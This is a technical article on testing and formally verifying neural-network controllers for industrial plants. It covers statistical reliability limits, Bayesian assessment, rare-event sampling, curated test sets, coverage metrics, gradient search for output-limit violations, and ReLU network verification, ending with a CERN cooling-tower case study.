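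In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a very low failure probability. If a program fails on each input with probability p, it fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Their example permits a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission for a program that handles ten inputs per second. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that value of p, the expected wait for one failure in real-time testing is 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce that to 114 years.

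They also considered faster testing of slow systems. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 31.7 years for a program that handles one input per hour and 1.3 years for one that handles one input per day. They did not expect this to help much, because slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and the tester also has to check whether it is correct.

That objection applies only partly to a neural network with output limits, because the network can run much faster than the plant and a computer can check an output against a limit almost instantly. At a million inputs per second, the roughly 10¹⁵ tests without a violation needed for 95 percent confidence would take 34 years on one computer and less than two weeks on a thousand, which is possible but takes a lot of computing. However, the result would hold only for the test distribution, and no plant log can establish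 what happens once in 10¹⁵ inputs. When Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they similarly noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts now concerned the test harness and the check on the outputs. Requirements on the plant's state are even harder to test, because each test is a whole run of the plant or a simulator.

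The 1993 argument by Littlewood and Strigini starts from what an observer may believe after a long run without failure. For an observer who begins in complete ignorance and sees no failure during a time t₀, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9 percent. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure, an observer would first have to see 10⁹ hours without one. Prior knowledge helps, but only if it is very strong. In one example, someone who wants a median of 10⁶ hours and can test for only 10³ has to believe in that median before testing starts.

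Repairing faults as they appear isn't enough either, because common faults show up first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system in which engineers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the accumulated test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Retraining is riskier than editing a few lines of code because it can change every weight.

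Letting several versions vote might also reduce failures. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify the independence without the same impossible amount of testing. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. Networks trained on the same plant data are unlikely to fail more independently, since any regime missing from that data is missing for all of them.

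None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that people often said they had set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had meant only that the achievable figure depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but states elsewhere that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

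### What earlier evidence can add

In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor states a prior, a probability distribution for p based on evidence from before the test. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that p is at most some bound b:

P(p ≤ b given n clean tests) = P(p ≤ b and n clean tests) / P(n clean tests).

If an assessor initially considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that p is at most b after n clean tests is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. For 95 percent confidence in a bound of 0.1 percent, the assessor needs 2,994 clean tests, one fewer than before.

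An assessor may already be 90 percent sure that p is below 0.1 percent. If a smooth prior proportional to (1 − p)²³⁰⁰ represents this belief, 693 clean tests are enough to reach 95 percent confidence, because the prior has the same effect as about 2,300 additional clean tests. Another prior fits the belief equally well, with a 90 percent chance that p is just below 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is just above. Clean tests can hardly distinguish two values so close together, so confidence stays near 90 percent for any realistic number of tests. Most of the saving in tests under the smooth prior therefore comes from the shape of its curve, for which the assessor had no evidence.

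Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by using the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to catastrophic failures of robots, where engineers hope to collect only failure-free data and could easily become too confident. The assessor has to start with some confidence in a stricter bound than the one being tested. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that p is at most 0.01 percent and want to show that it is at most 0.1 percent. The least favourable prior then puts 90 percent of the probability at 0.01 percent and the rest just above 0.1 percent. With that prior, confidence in the 0.1 percent bound reaches 95 percent after 830 clean tests.

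For a retrained controller, the obvious source of such a belief is the operational model's service record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a conservative Bayesian method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement. The method depends on having good grounds to believe that the new system is no worse than the old one, and catastrophic forgetting is a reason to doubt that belief.

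A training process's record of good updates is limited evidence that the next update will be good. Littlewood and Strigini treat each use of a development method as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n successes in n trials, an assessor who began with no knowledge of that chance should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good updates in a row, the probability that the twenty-first is good is therefore 95.5 percent, provided someone has established that all 20 were good.

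### Making rare violations turn up more often

In importance sampling, engineers draw more inputs from the regions where they expect violations, then correct for this by weighting each violation they find. If an input x has probability density g(x) in use and h(x) in the test, a violation at x counts as g(x)/h(x) instead of 1, and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by n. The density h(x) must be greater than zero wherever a violation could occur in use.

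Suppose the valve candidate violates its minimum on one in 1,000 cold-start inputs and nowhere else. If cold starts make up 2 percent of a full year's logs, the violation probability p is 0.002 percent, and engineers can expect 0.06 violations among 3,000 draws from those logs. If they take half the draws from cold starts, they can expect 1.5 violations, each with a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04.

Drawing half the test inputs from a region that the engineers already suspect helps to find and measure violations there, but it weakens the bound after a run without violations. Inputs from normal running are then 0.98/0.5, or 1.96, times as likely in use as in the test, so the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 3/n to 5.9/n. Any shift of the test towards one region makes some other inputs rarer than they are in use, so W, the largest such ratio, always exceeds 1. The engineers could claim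 a better bound only if they knew that no violations occur outside the suspected region.

Multilevel splitting searches for violations in stages. Engineers define a margin, such as the valve opening minus its minimum of 20 percent, and draw 1,000 inputs. They keep the 100 with the smallest margins and make small random changes to them until they have 1,000 new inputs with margins no larger than the largest of those 100. They then repeat the selection. Each stage reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last. If it takes six stages to reach a margin below zero, p is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The search uses about 6,000 inputs, while plain sampling would need millions.

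The random changes must preserve the original distribution and reach every part of the remaining region, or the estimate will be wrong. The method also assumes that small margins lead towards violations. Littlewood and Strigini warned that ordinary software fails on particular combinations of events, without a gradual build-up of stress beforehand. A network of ReLU neurons is continuous, so its output cannot jump, but it can drop steeply. If the valve opening is 60 percent almost everywhere and falls below 20 only in one narrow region, the inputs around that region have margins no smaller than the others, so nothing guides the search there.

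## Choosing test inputs: curated sets and directed search

Random inputs seldom land in a narrow region, and multilevel splitting helps only if the output drops gradually as inputs approach it. Engineers therefore also test a curated set of inputs, which they choose because those inputs matter, and use directed search, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to look for a violation.

### Where curated cases come from

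For each input, engineers test values at, just inside and just outside both ends of its range. The first temperature reading of the CERN cooling tower runs from 20.0 to 25.0 in steps of 0.1, so its boundary values are 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. In ordinary software, such values catch errors where a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most". A neural network contains no such comparisons, but its training data often thin out towards the ends of a range, which makes its outputs there less reliable. The program around the network does contain comparisons, and a test at 19.9, where the output limit no longer applies to the network, shows whether the program detects that the reading is out of range. In the cement system of Zou and colleagues, conventional control logic should take over when an input leaves its range.

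A corner is a test input with every reading at its lowest or highest value. A controller with d inputs has 2^d corners, which is 8 for three inputs, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. If the output were a linear function of the inputs, its extremes would occur at corners, so testing them all would show whether the output stays within its limit. If the output never fell when any reading rose, two corners would be enough, one with all readings at their lowest and one with all at their highest. A neural network may not meet either condition, so its worst output can occur anywhere in the domain.

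Pairwise selection reduces the number of test cases. Engineers pick a few levels for each input, then choose a small set of cases in which every pair of levels of any two inputs occurs at least once. With ten inputs at two levels each, six cases are enough, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. The smaller set can miss a fault that occurs only when three inputs are at particular levels together. Engineers should also add any important combinations that the set lacks, such as a cold start with all ten readings low.

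Every operating mode and every switch between modes needs its own test cases. To test a switch, engineers choose two inputs that are close together, one on either side of it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that inputs near a network's decision boundaries are worth testing because regressions may occur there when the network trains on new data. They took a standard set of test images and nudged each one towards a boundary without changing how the network classified it. Of 101 deliberately faulty versions of the network, the nudged images exposed 46 and the originals 44. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it contradicts the view that such inputs make a weaker test.

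Past incidents and alarms supply test cases that nobody would have thought to invent. In cement plants, strong vibration of the grinding mill is a danger sign. When vibration exceeds a threshold of 0.45, Zou and colleagues' system must reduce it as much as possible, mostly by keeping the feed rate near the lowest permitted value. A curated set would include recorded readings from just below and just above that threshold. The developers had no access to the plant's controllers before deployment, so they checked single steps instead of observing whether the vibration fell. For example, whenever a recorded value of one signal exceeded its upper bound of 5,050, the system's suggestion had to push the signal down.

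Sensor faults are easy to generate. Zou and colleagues' system reads each signal in windows and rejects a window if more than 25 percent of its values fall outside the range of a working sensor. Natural test cases are therefore a 12-value window with three out-of-range values, which the system should accept, and one with four, which it should reject. Another fault is lost data. By default the system fills a gap by repeating the last value received, so the model receives the same reading throughout an outage. A network error once caused an outage of several hours.

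The last source is any regime missing from the new training data. Zou and colleagues trained one model on data from June, when one signal stayed around 60 and never exceeded 70. In early August it reached the 80s. The preprocessing step removed these genuine readings as outliers, and the models performed very poorly for hours. The team caught the problem before deployment. Entering a reading of 85 directly into the network would not have revealed the problem because it skips preprocessing, so curated cases should go through the same preprocessing as live data.

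Official guidance does not always require developers to cover unusual cases. One example in *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), published by the Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, is a system that warns of early signs of abnormality. At the lowest of three quality levels, developers must sample normal conditions exhaustively but need not cover abnormal ones. That may be tolerable when the warnings go to a human operator, but a controller acts on its own output, and its limits matter most in abnormal conditions.

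### A test plan for three temperatures

A curated set for a controller like the CERN tower's, with three temperature inputs and three modes, might look like this.

| Source | Count | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values, one input at a time | 3 inputs × 6 values, plus one case with everything at mid-range | 19 |
| Corners | 2³ | 8 |
| Pairwise combinations, five levels per input | 5 × 5 | 25 |
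| Operating modes | 3 modes × 5 recorded inputs | 15 |
| Switches between modes | 3 pairs of modes × 5 places × 2 sides | 30 |
| Incidents and alarms | from the plant's log | 12 |
| Sensor faults | 3 sensors × 4 faults | 12 |
| Winter readings missing from the new training data | from older logs | 20 |
| Total | | 141 |

All combinations of five levels for three inputs would take 125 cases. A set of 25 can still include every pair of levels for any two inputs. The levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the first two inputs take every combination, and the third is the remainder when their sum is divided by 5. Any two of the three numbers then determine the other, so each pair of levels occurs exactly once. The four sensor faults are a reading stuck at the bottom of the scale, one stuck at the top, one frozen at an hour-old value, and one that is missing.

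For this tower, a computer could check the output limits at every input in the domain almost as easily as it runs the 141 curated cases. The curated set is still useful because it is small enough for engineers to write down the right answer for each case, or get it from the slower MPC. They can then notice outputs that are wrong but break no limit, such as a fan running too slowly. Six of the boundary cases and some of the sensor faults also lie outside the domain, so a check of the whole domain would miss them.

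### Spreading points evenly

Engineers who have no reason to suspect a particular region can spread test points evenly. A grid is a poor way to do this because five levels for each of three temperatures require 125 points but test only five values of each temperature.

A Latin hypercube design with 100 points divides each input's range into 100 equal slices and places exactly one point in each slice, so every input takes 100 different values. Engineers shuffle each input's slices separately, then combine the first slice in each shuffled list to place the first point, the second slices to place the second, and so on. If the shuffled orders happen to line up, the points fall along a diagonal and leave most of the domain empty. Engineers therefore usually generate several designs and keep the one whose closest two points are farthest apart.

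Low-discrepancy sequences avoid the shuffling. Discrepancy measures how unevenly points fill the domain. It is the largest difference, over all boxes that share the domain's lowest corner, between the fraction of the points inside the box and the fraction of the domain's volume the box fills. The Halton sequence keeps discrepancy low. For the first input, engineers write each point's number in base 2 and put its digits in reverse order after the binary point, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. The second input uses base 3 and the third base 5, so the first test point is (1/2, 1/3, 1/5) and the second is (1/4, 2/3, 2/5), as fractions of each input's range. Engineers can extend the sequence at any time, and the new points fall into the gaps.

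Spreading test points evenly helps little when the controller has many input variables. With ten variables, a few thousand evenly spread points will almost certainly miss a region as small as the cold starts, just as uniform random draws would.

The points also depend on one another, so the confidence bound for independent draws does not apply. Suppose there are two inputs, and splitting each one's range in half divides the domain into four quarters. Violations fill two diagonally opposite quarters. Two independent random points both miss the violations 25% of the time. A two-point Latin hypercube always places its points in diagonally opposite quarters, so both miss 50% of the time.

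### What a pass on curated inputs supports

A candidate that passes a curated set meets its requirements on those cases. Engineers chose the cases rather than sampling them from a distribution, so a pass doesn't give a violation probability or an upper bound on one. They can extend the result to nearby inputs if they know a limit on how fast the network's output changes. For example, suppose the valve controller's output never changes by more than 4 percentage points per degree. If it opens the valve to 26 percent at a test input, the opening cannot fall below the 20 percent minimum within 1.5 degrees of that input.

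Random and curated results need separate acceptance criteria. Suppose the valve candidate passes 3,000 random inputs but fails 10 of 140 curated cases, all of them cold starts. Pooling the results gives 10 failures in 3,140 tests, or 0.32 percent. The candidate would meet a limit of 0.5 percent even if it had failed every cold start in the set. The failure rate on the curated cases alone, 7.1 percent, is no better as an estimate, because it would rise to 13.3 percent if the engineers added ten more cold starts and the same network failed those too.

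A sensible acceptance criterion for random inputs sets the distribution, the number of draws and the number of violations allowed in advance, while one for curated inputs requires a pass on every case. Engineers can still waive a curated case, for example because its combination of readings turns out to be impossible, but they should record the reason before they see which candidate the waiver would help.

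### How a test set loses its value

Adding a failed case to the training data with the right answer and retraining can hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose the valve candidate opened the valve to 13 percent in one cold-start case where it should have chosen 25. After retraining, it might output 25 at exactly those readings and 14 at readings two degrees away. The candidate would then pass the case, and the test set could no longer reveal the remaining fault. If this is repeated, the test set gradually loses the independence from the training data that Ashmore and colleagues ask for.

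Experiments on image networks suggest that such repairs often fix only failures similar to the ones used for retraining. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a study in which retraining networks on the failures found by one test generator did not fix those found by another. In another study it reviews, fine-tuning on failing inputs made the networks more fragile because the inputs pulled the weights in conflicting directions.

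A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, even without direct copying, because trying many candidates makes a lucky pass likely, as it does with random inputs. Suppose engineers train 20 candidates with different settings and keep whichever does best on 40 curated cases. If each candidate has a 5 percent chance of failing any one case, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes all 40 is 94 percent. A candidate that passed would still fail an average of two out of 40 fresh cases of the same kind.

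One remedy is to show the people who train the network only half of each group in the curated set. Someone else keeps the other half and reports only whether the candidate passed. Each result still reveals a little about the hidden cases, so the number of attempts should be limited. Once the trainers have examined a hidden case to fix a failure, it should move to the open half and a new case should replace it.

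Engineers can also draw new inputs for each candidate by storing a rule, such as "all readings in the lowest tenth of their ranges", instead of fixed numbers. They can continue a Halton sequence from where it stopped, or repeat the pairwise design with different levels.

The set also needs to be updated as the plant changes. This means adding new incidents, removing cases for equipment that no longer exists, and adjusting the boundary values when the input domain changes. Old failures should stay in the set, even those that became training data, because catastrophic forgetting can bring back a repaired fault. Passing these cases is evidence only that the old faults have not returned at those inputs.

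### What neuron coverage measures

It is hard to know how many hand-picked inputs are enough. Testers of ordinary software often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, but this measure is useless for a neural network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks it tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. The paper proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

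DeepXplore argues that each neuron responds to some feature and that random inputs rarely activate unusual combinations of neurons, so faults in those combinations stay hidden. Inputs generated by the paper's tool reached 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. This comparison did not count the faults found.

The measure also counts neurons one at a time, although the argument is about combinations. The CERN tower's network has 32 hidden neurons. If one input activates half of them and a second activates the rest, two tests achieve full coverage. The neurons have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns of on and off, of which these two inputs have tried two. (Many of the other patterns may be impossible, but the coverage figure gives no information about that either.)

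Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training. A third, surprise coverage, is based on how far the network's whole pattern of activity is from the patterns produced by the training data.

There is only weak evidence that any of them predicts how many faults a test set will find. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined this in small image classifiers. It drew 60 random subsets of the test images at each of several sizes, grouped similar errors so that each group counted as one fault, and checked whether subsets with higher coverage contained more faults. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, results for neuron coverage on four networks ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. A simple measure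 of how varied the inputs were, which ignores the neurons, had a stronger but still loose relation to faults, with values between 0.25 and 0.39.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reported that older neuron coverage measures depend more on the number of test inputs than on their variety. A large set of noisy copies of 100 images usually scored higher than a set of real images one tenth its size. The paper proposed a replacement based on how much each neuron's output varies and how strongly the outputs vary together.

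Kim and colleagues showed that adding tests can lower the replacement metric's score. If two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests. The metric's proposers dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

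In the newest results, on language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (*Antidote or Placebo?*, 2026) started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered inputs that made it fail or 5,000 similarly altered ones that did not. Coverage rose in both cases, and the inputs that caused failures raised it by only about 0.3 percent more. Most of the increase therefore came from novelty rather than errors. Coverage was a better measure of variety, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind and 30 of 33 for another.

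Guo and colleagues found that most research on coverage concerns images, so these results may not apply to a plant controller. One study they mention is closer to control because it tested networks trained by trial and error to choose actions. Higher coverage went with lower rewards in that study, so it may have indicated worse behaviour. In other studies they reviewed, surprise coverage tracked errors better than the neuron-by-neuron measures.

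On this evidence, a coverage target is a poor acceptance criterion for a controller. Low coverage can still be a reason to look for missing tests, for example if a neuron activates on inputs logged during an old incident but in none of the tests. If the controller has only a few input variables, engineers can look for gaps more directly by dividing the input domain into cells and listing the ones that contain no test.

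### Directed search, step by step

Directed search needs a number that shows how close an input comes to a violation. For an output with a minimum and a maximum, that number is the margin

m(x) = min{f(x) − u_min, u_max − f(x)}.

The margin is negative exactly when x is a violation. Here f must be the raw output, because behind a clamp the margin is never negative. The margin for the tower's fan-speed constraint has two parts. If a(x) is the higher score of the other two modes minus the ventilation score, and s(x) is the fan speed,

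m(x) = max{a(x), s(x) − 60}.

This value is negative only if ventilation wins and the fan runs below 60 percent. Speeds are much larger numbers than scores, so engineers have to rescale one of them, or the search will ignore the other. For a rate limit, the search looks for a pair of inputs.

The search itself goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting input, either at random or from earlier tests with small margins.
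2. Compute the gradient ∇m(x), which gives the change in the margin per unit change in each reading.
3. Move a small step against the gradient, x ← x − η∇m(x), where η sets the step size. Return any reading that has left its range to the nearest end.
4. Repeat until the margin is negative, stops falling or the allotted number of steps runs out.
5. Restart from another input, because the search may have stopped in a dip that is not the deepest.
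6. Save every violation.

Suppose the valve's margin at some input is 6 percentage points, and the gradient is +4 points per degree for one temperature and −2 for another. With η = 0.125, the step lowers the first temperature by 0.5 degrees and raises the second by 0.25. If the slopes stay the same over the step, the margin falls by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 points, to 3.5. A few more such steps would reach a violation.

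The search uses the same gradient calculation as training but, as Pei and colleagues explain, changes the input instead of the weights. On a laptop, their tool took about a second on average to find an input that one of their networks handled wrongly. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left in an image of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. They had no written limits to check against, so they ran several networks for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of error. A controller with output limits doesn't need this comparison because its outputs can be checked against the limits directly.

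When the gradient is unavailable, for instance because engineers can only run the compiled program on the PLC, they can use a black-box optimiser, which needs only the program's outputs. A simple one selects and changes inputs in rounds, as multilevel splitting does. However, it doesn't preserve the input distribution, so it can find violations but can't estimate their probability.

When a search finds a violation, engineers rerun it on the exact version of the network that will enter service, since rounding the weights can make the violation vanish. They also check that the readings could occur together. If the search keeps returning impossible combinations, they add a constraint, such as outlet water no colder than evaporation allows. To find which readings cause the failure, they move them back to normal one at a time. Guo and colleagues report that existing test generators tend to produce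 redundant failures, so a thousand violations may come from one fault, and it makes sense to group them by cause before retraining.

### When a search finds nothing

A single violation proves that the candidate breaks its limit, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the candidate stays within it, because inputs the search didn't visit may have a smaller margin. If the valve opening is constant outside one narrow region of violations, the gradient there is zero, and a search that starts outside the region never moves. If the region covers a tenth of each of five input ranges, there is a 99 percent chance that 1,000 random starts will all miss it.

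If engineers drew the search's starting inputs at random from a stated distribution, those inputs count as ordinary random tests and support the usual bound on the violation probability. The later inputs do not support this bound because the search chose them.

A search can also fail because of a mistake in its code or a badly chosen step size. Engineers can test for this by tightening the limit. If they already know an input where the valve opens to 28 percent, they can set the minimum to 30 percent and see whether the search finds a violation without being given that input. Passing this test doesn't show that the search would find rarer faults, but if it fails, engineers can't rely on the search when it finds no violations of the real limit.

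Whether directed search takes less computation than random testing depends on how the output slopes around the fault. Suppose violations fill one millionth of the domain. Random sampling then needs about 3 million inputs for a 95 percent chance of hitting one. If the output slopes down towards the violations across 1 percent of the domain, 299 random starts give the same chance that at least one lands in that region. With 50 steps each, the search takes about 15,000 steps, far less computation than random sampling even if each step takes as much as several ordinary evaluations. If there is no slope, the search needs 3 million starts and 150 million steps, 50 times the number of inputs that random sampling needs.

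Published experiments mostly compare guided methods with each other. Guo and colleagues review work in which gradient-guided searches found more errors than coverage-guided generators. Ren and colleagues found that adding coverage guidance increased the number of failing inputs by only a few percent. Pei and colleagues compared their inputs with random ones by coverage and by value for retraining, where their inputs improved accuracy by up to 3 percent more. None of these results gives the number of violations per network evaluation for a plant controller. An engineer can compare random sampling with directed search on the candidate itself by giving each the same computing time and counting the distinct faults it finds.

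## Formal verification: proving a limit for every input

If a directed search finds no violation, one may still exist. Formal verification settles the question by producing either a mathematical proof that the output stays within its limit for every input in a stated set, or a counterexample, which is an input for which the output violates that limit.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. For example, the form of the expression 3x + 2 guarantees that it lies between 2 and 5 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. A neural network is a long chain of steps about as simple as this one, and a program called a verifier works through them in order.

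### Passing intervals through the layers

The verifier starts with a range for each input. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant. To find an upper bound u on z, the verifier uses the upper end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. The opposite choices give a lower bound l. ReLU(z) then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These ranges become the input ranges for the next layer, and the range at the last layer contains every output the network can produce from the starting ranges. If that range lies within the output limit, the limit holds for every input in the starting ranges.

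The calculation takes little more time than two ordinary evaluations of the network, but the final range can be far too wide. A network with one input and three ReLU neurons is enough to show this:

f(x) = 0.5 + 1200·(ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7005) + ReLU(x − 0.701)), for x from 0 to 1.

Suppose the output must not exceed 1.0. It is 0.5 almost everywhere, but at x = 0.7 it starts to climb with a slope of 1,200, reaches 1.1 at 0.7005, and returns to 0.5 by 0.701. It exceeds 1.0 only between about 0.70042 and 0.70058, which is one six-thousandth of the domain. The chance that 1,000 uniform random tests all miss this region is (1 − 1/6000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 85 percent. A gradient search does better, but it has to start on the spike because the output is flat everywhere else. With 1,000 random starts, it still misses the spike 37 percent of the time.

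Interval propagation gives the three neurons the ranges 0 to 0.3, 0 to 0.2995 and 0 to 0.299. The output is largest when the first and third are at their maximum and the second, which has a negative weight, is at zero:

0.5 + 1200·(0.3 − 0 + 0.299) = 719.3.

This upper bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since the true maximum is 1.1. No input produces that combination, because all three neurons reach their maximum at x = 1. The interval method treats them as if they could vary independently.

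### Bounding each neuron with straight lines

Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. If z can be negative or positive, the graph of ReLU(z) has a bend at zero. The whole graph lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, and above any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron of the example, l = −0.7 and u = 0.3, so the upper line is simply 0.3x. For the third it is 0.299x. The second neuron has a negative weight, so an upper bound on f needs its lower line, α(x − 0.7005). Together they give

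f(x) ≤ 0.5 + 1200·(0.599x − 2α(x − 0.7005)).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 719.3 at x = 1, which is no better than before. With α = 0.2995, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 504.0 for every x. No other α gives a tighter bound. The lines fit badly because they span the whole domain, while the interesting behaviour takes up a thousandth of it. They fit more closely on a narrower range. If l and u have the same sign, no approximation is needed, because the neuron's output is always zero or always z.

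### Splitting on active and inactive neurons

A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Once every neuron's state is known, the network is a linear function, and its largest value is easy to compute. The example's three neurons switch at 0.7, 0.7005 and 0.701, which divides the domain into four pieces.

| Range of x | Active neurons | f(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
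| 0 to 0.7 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.7005 | first | 0.5 + 1200·(x − 0.7) | 1.1 |
| 0.7005 to 0.701 | first and second | 0.5 + 1200·(0.701 − x) | 1.1 |
| 0.701 to 1 | all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two middle pieces exceed the limit, and x = 0.7005 is a counterexample. Running the network once at that input confirms it.

Splitting works much better with linear bounds than with plain intervals. On the last piece, all three neurons are active and the terms in x cancel, so linear bounds give exactly 0.5. Plain intervals still give 718.1 there because they don't account for the neurons sharing one input. A verifier using plain intervals would have to cut that piece into more than 1,400 slices to prove the limit on it.

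Three neurons have eight combinations of states, and the table lists only four because the others cannot occur. The second neuron, for example, is never active while the first is inactive. Large networks have far too many combinations to list, so verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output for the whole input set. If it respects the limit, stop: the limit holds.
2. Otherwise pick a neuron that could be in either state and make two cases, one for each state.
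3. Bound each case. Drop it if the bound respects the limit or if no input fits the case.
4. Test a promising input from each remaining case. If it breaks the limit, stop: it is a counterexample.
5. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left.

A good choice of neuron greatly reduces the verifier's work. If the verifier splits on the second neuron first, one case covers x up to 0.7005. The second and third neurons are inactive there and the first is at most 0.0005, so the output is at most 0.5 + 1200 × 0.0005 = 1.1. The input that attains this bound is the counterexample, so the verifier finds it after a single split. If the limit were 1.2 instead of 1.0, the same split would prove that the limit holds, since the bound in the other case is also 1.1.

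In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids this growth on every network. They record impossible combinations of neuron states, such as "first inactive, second active", and reuse them when the verifier checks a smaller input set or a stricter question. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The records apply only to the network that produced them, so a retrained candidate starts without any.

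Controllers often have only a few inputs. For these networks, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons, which narrows every neuron's range at once.

### Handing the problem to a general solver

Engineers can also translate the network into a form that existing optimisation software accepts. In a mixed-integer program, each uncertain neuron has a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Its output h then has to satisfy

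h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver maximizes the output under all these conditions and finds 1.1 for the example. It typically begins by letting a take fractional values, which gives 504.0, the same bound as the straight lines. It then splits on a, so this approach is also branch and bound, run by general-purpose software.

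An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula that contains arithmetic. In the example, the formula requires that x is between 0 and 1, that every neuron's value matches its definition, and that the output exceeds 1.0. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it shows that there are none, the limit holds. Tools therefore report "SAT" for a violation and "UNSAT" for a proof, which newcomers easily read the wrong way round.

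### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property true, and complete if it always decides given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete. In the example, it gives a bound of 719.3, so it cannot prove a limit of 1.2 even though the limit holds, and it must return "unknown". Adding branch and bound makes such methods complete. Fink and colleagues write that it lets them "regain soundness", but the bounds were already sound.

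A complete verifier is guaranteed to prove the limit or find a counterexample only if it has unlimited time, and real tools stop after minutes or hours. A timeout is not evidence that the limit holds, even after a long search has found no counterexample.

A tool that reports "safe" after an unsuccessful directed search is unsound, however often its guesses turn out right.

A proof that the limit holds throughout the input domain applies to any distribution of inputs within that domain. The probability of a violation is therefore zero whether the inputs come from summer logs, winter logs or uniform draws.

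### Four methods on the CERN cooling tower

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked the six properties of their cooling-tower network in four ways. The first was PLCverif, CERN's verification tool for PLC programs. It translates the code into a graph of program steps and passes it to a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of the software. The second and third were Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and nnenum, a specialised verifier for ReLU networks. Finally, they ran the network on every combination of inputs.

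The first three methods took these times, in seconds, on a desktop computer. The reachability rows show averages over several modes or speed ranges.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | yes |
| Fan-speed reachability | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | yes |
| Fan-speed constraint | 2,469 | 1,049 | unclear | yes |
| Monotonicity | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes |
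| Softmax overflow | 11 | not possible | not possible | no |
| Robustness | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | yes |

(For the fan-speed constraint, the table in the study marks nnenum as unable to check the property, while the text credits it with a counterexample.)

A "yes" in the last column does not always indicate a fault. For reachability, it means that the network can use the desired mode or speed. For robustness, it is expected because the printed formula fails for any network with two modes. The clearest fault is the violation of the fan-speed constraint. The absence of softmax overflow is the only property in the table that was proved outright.

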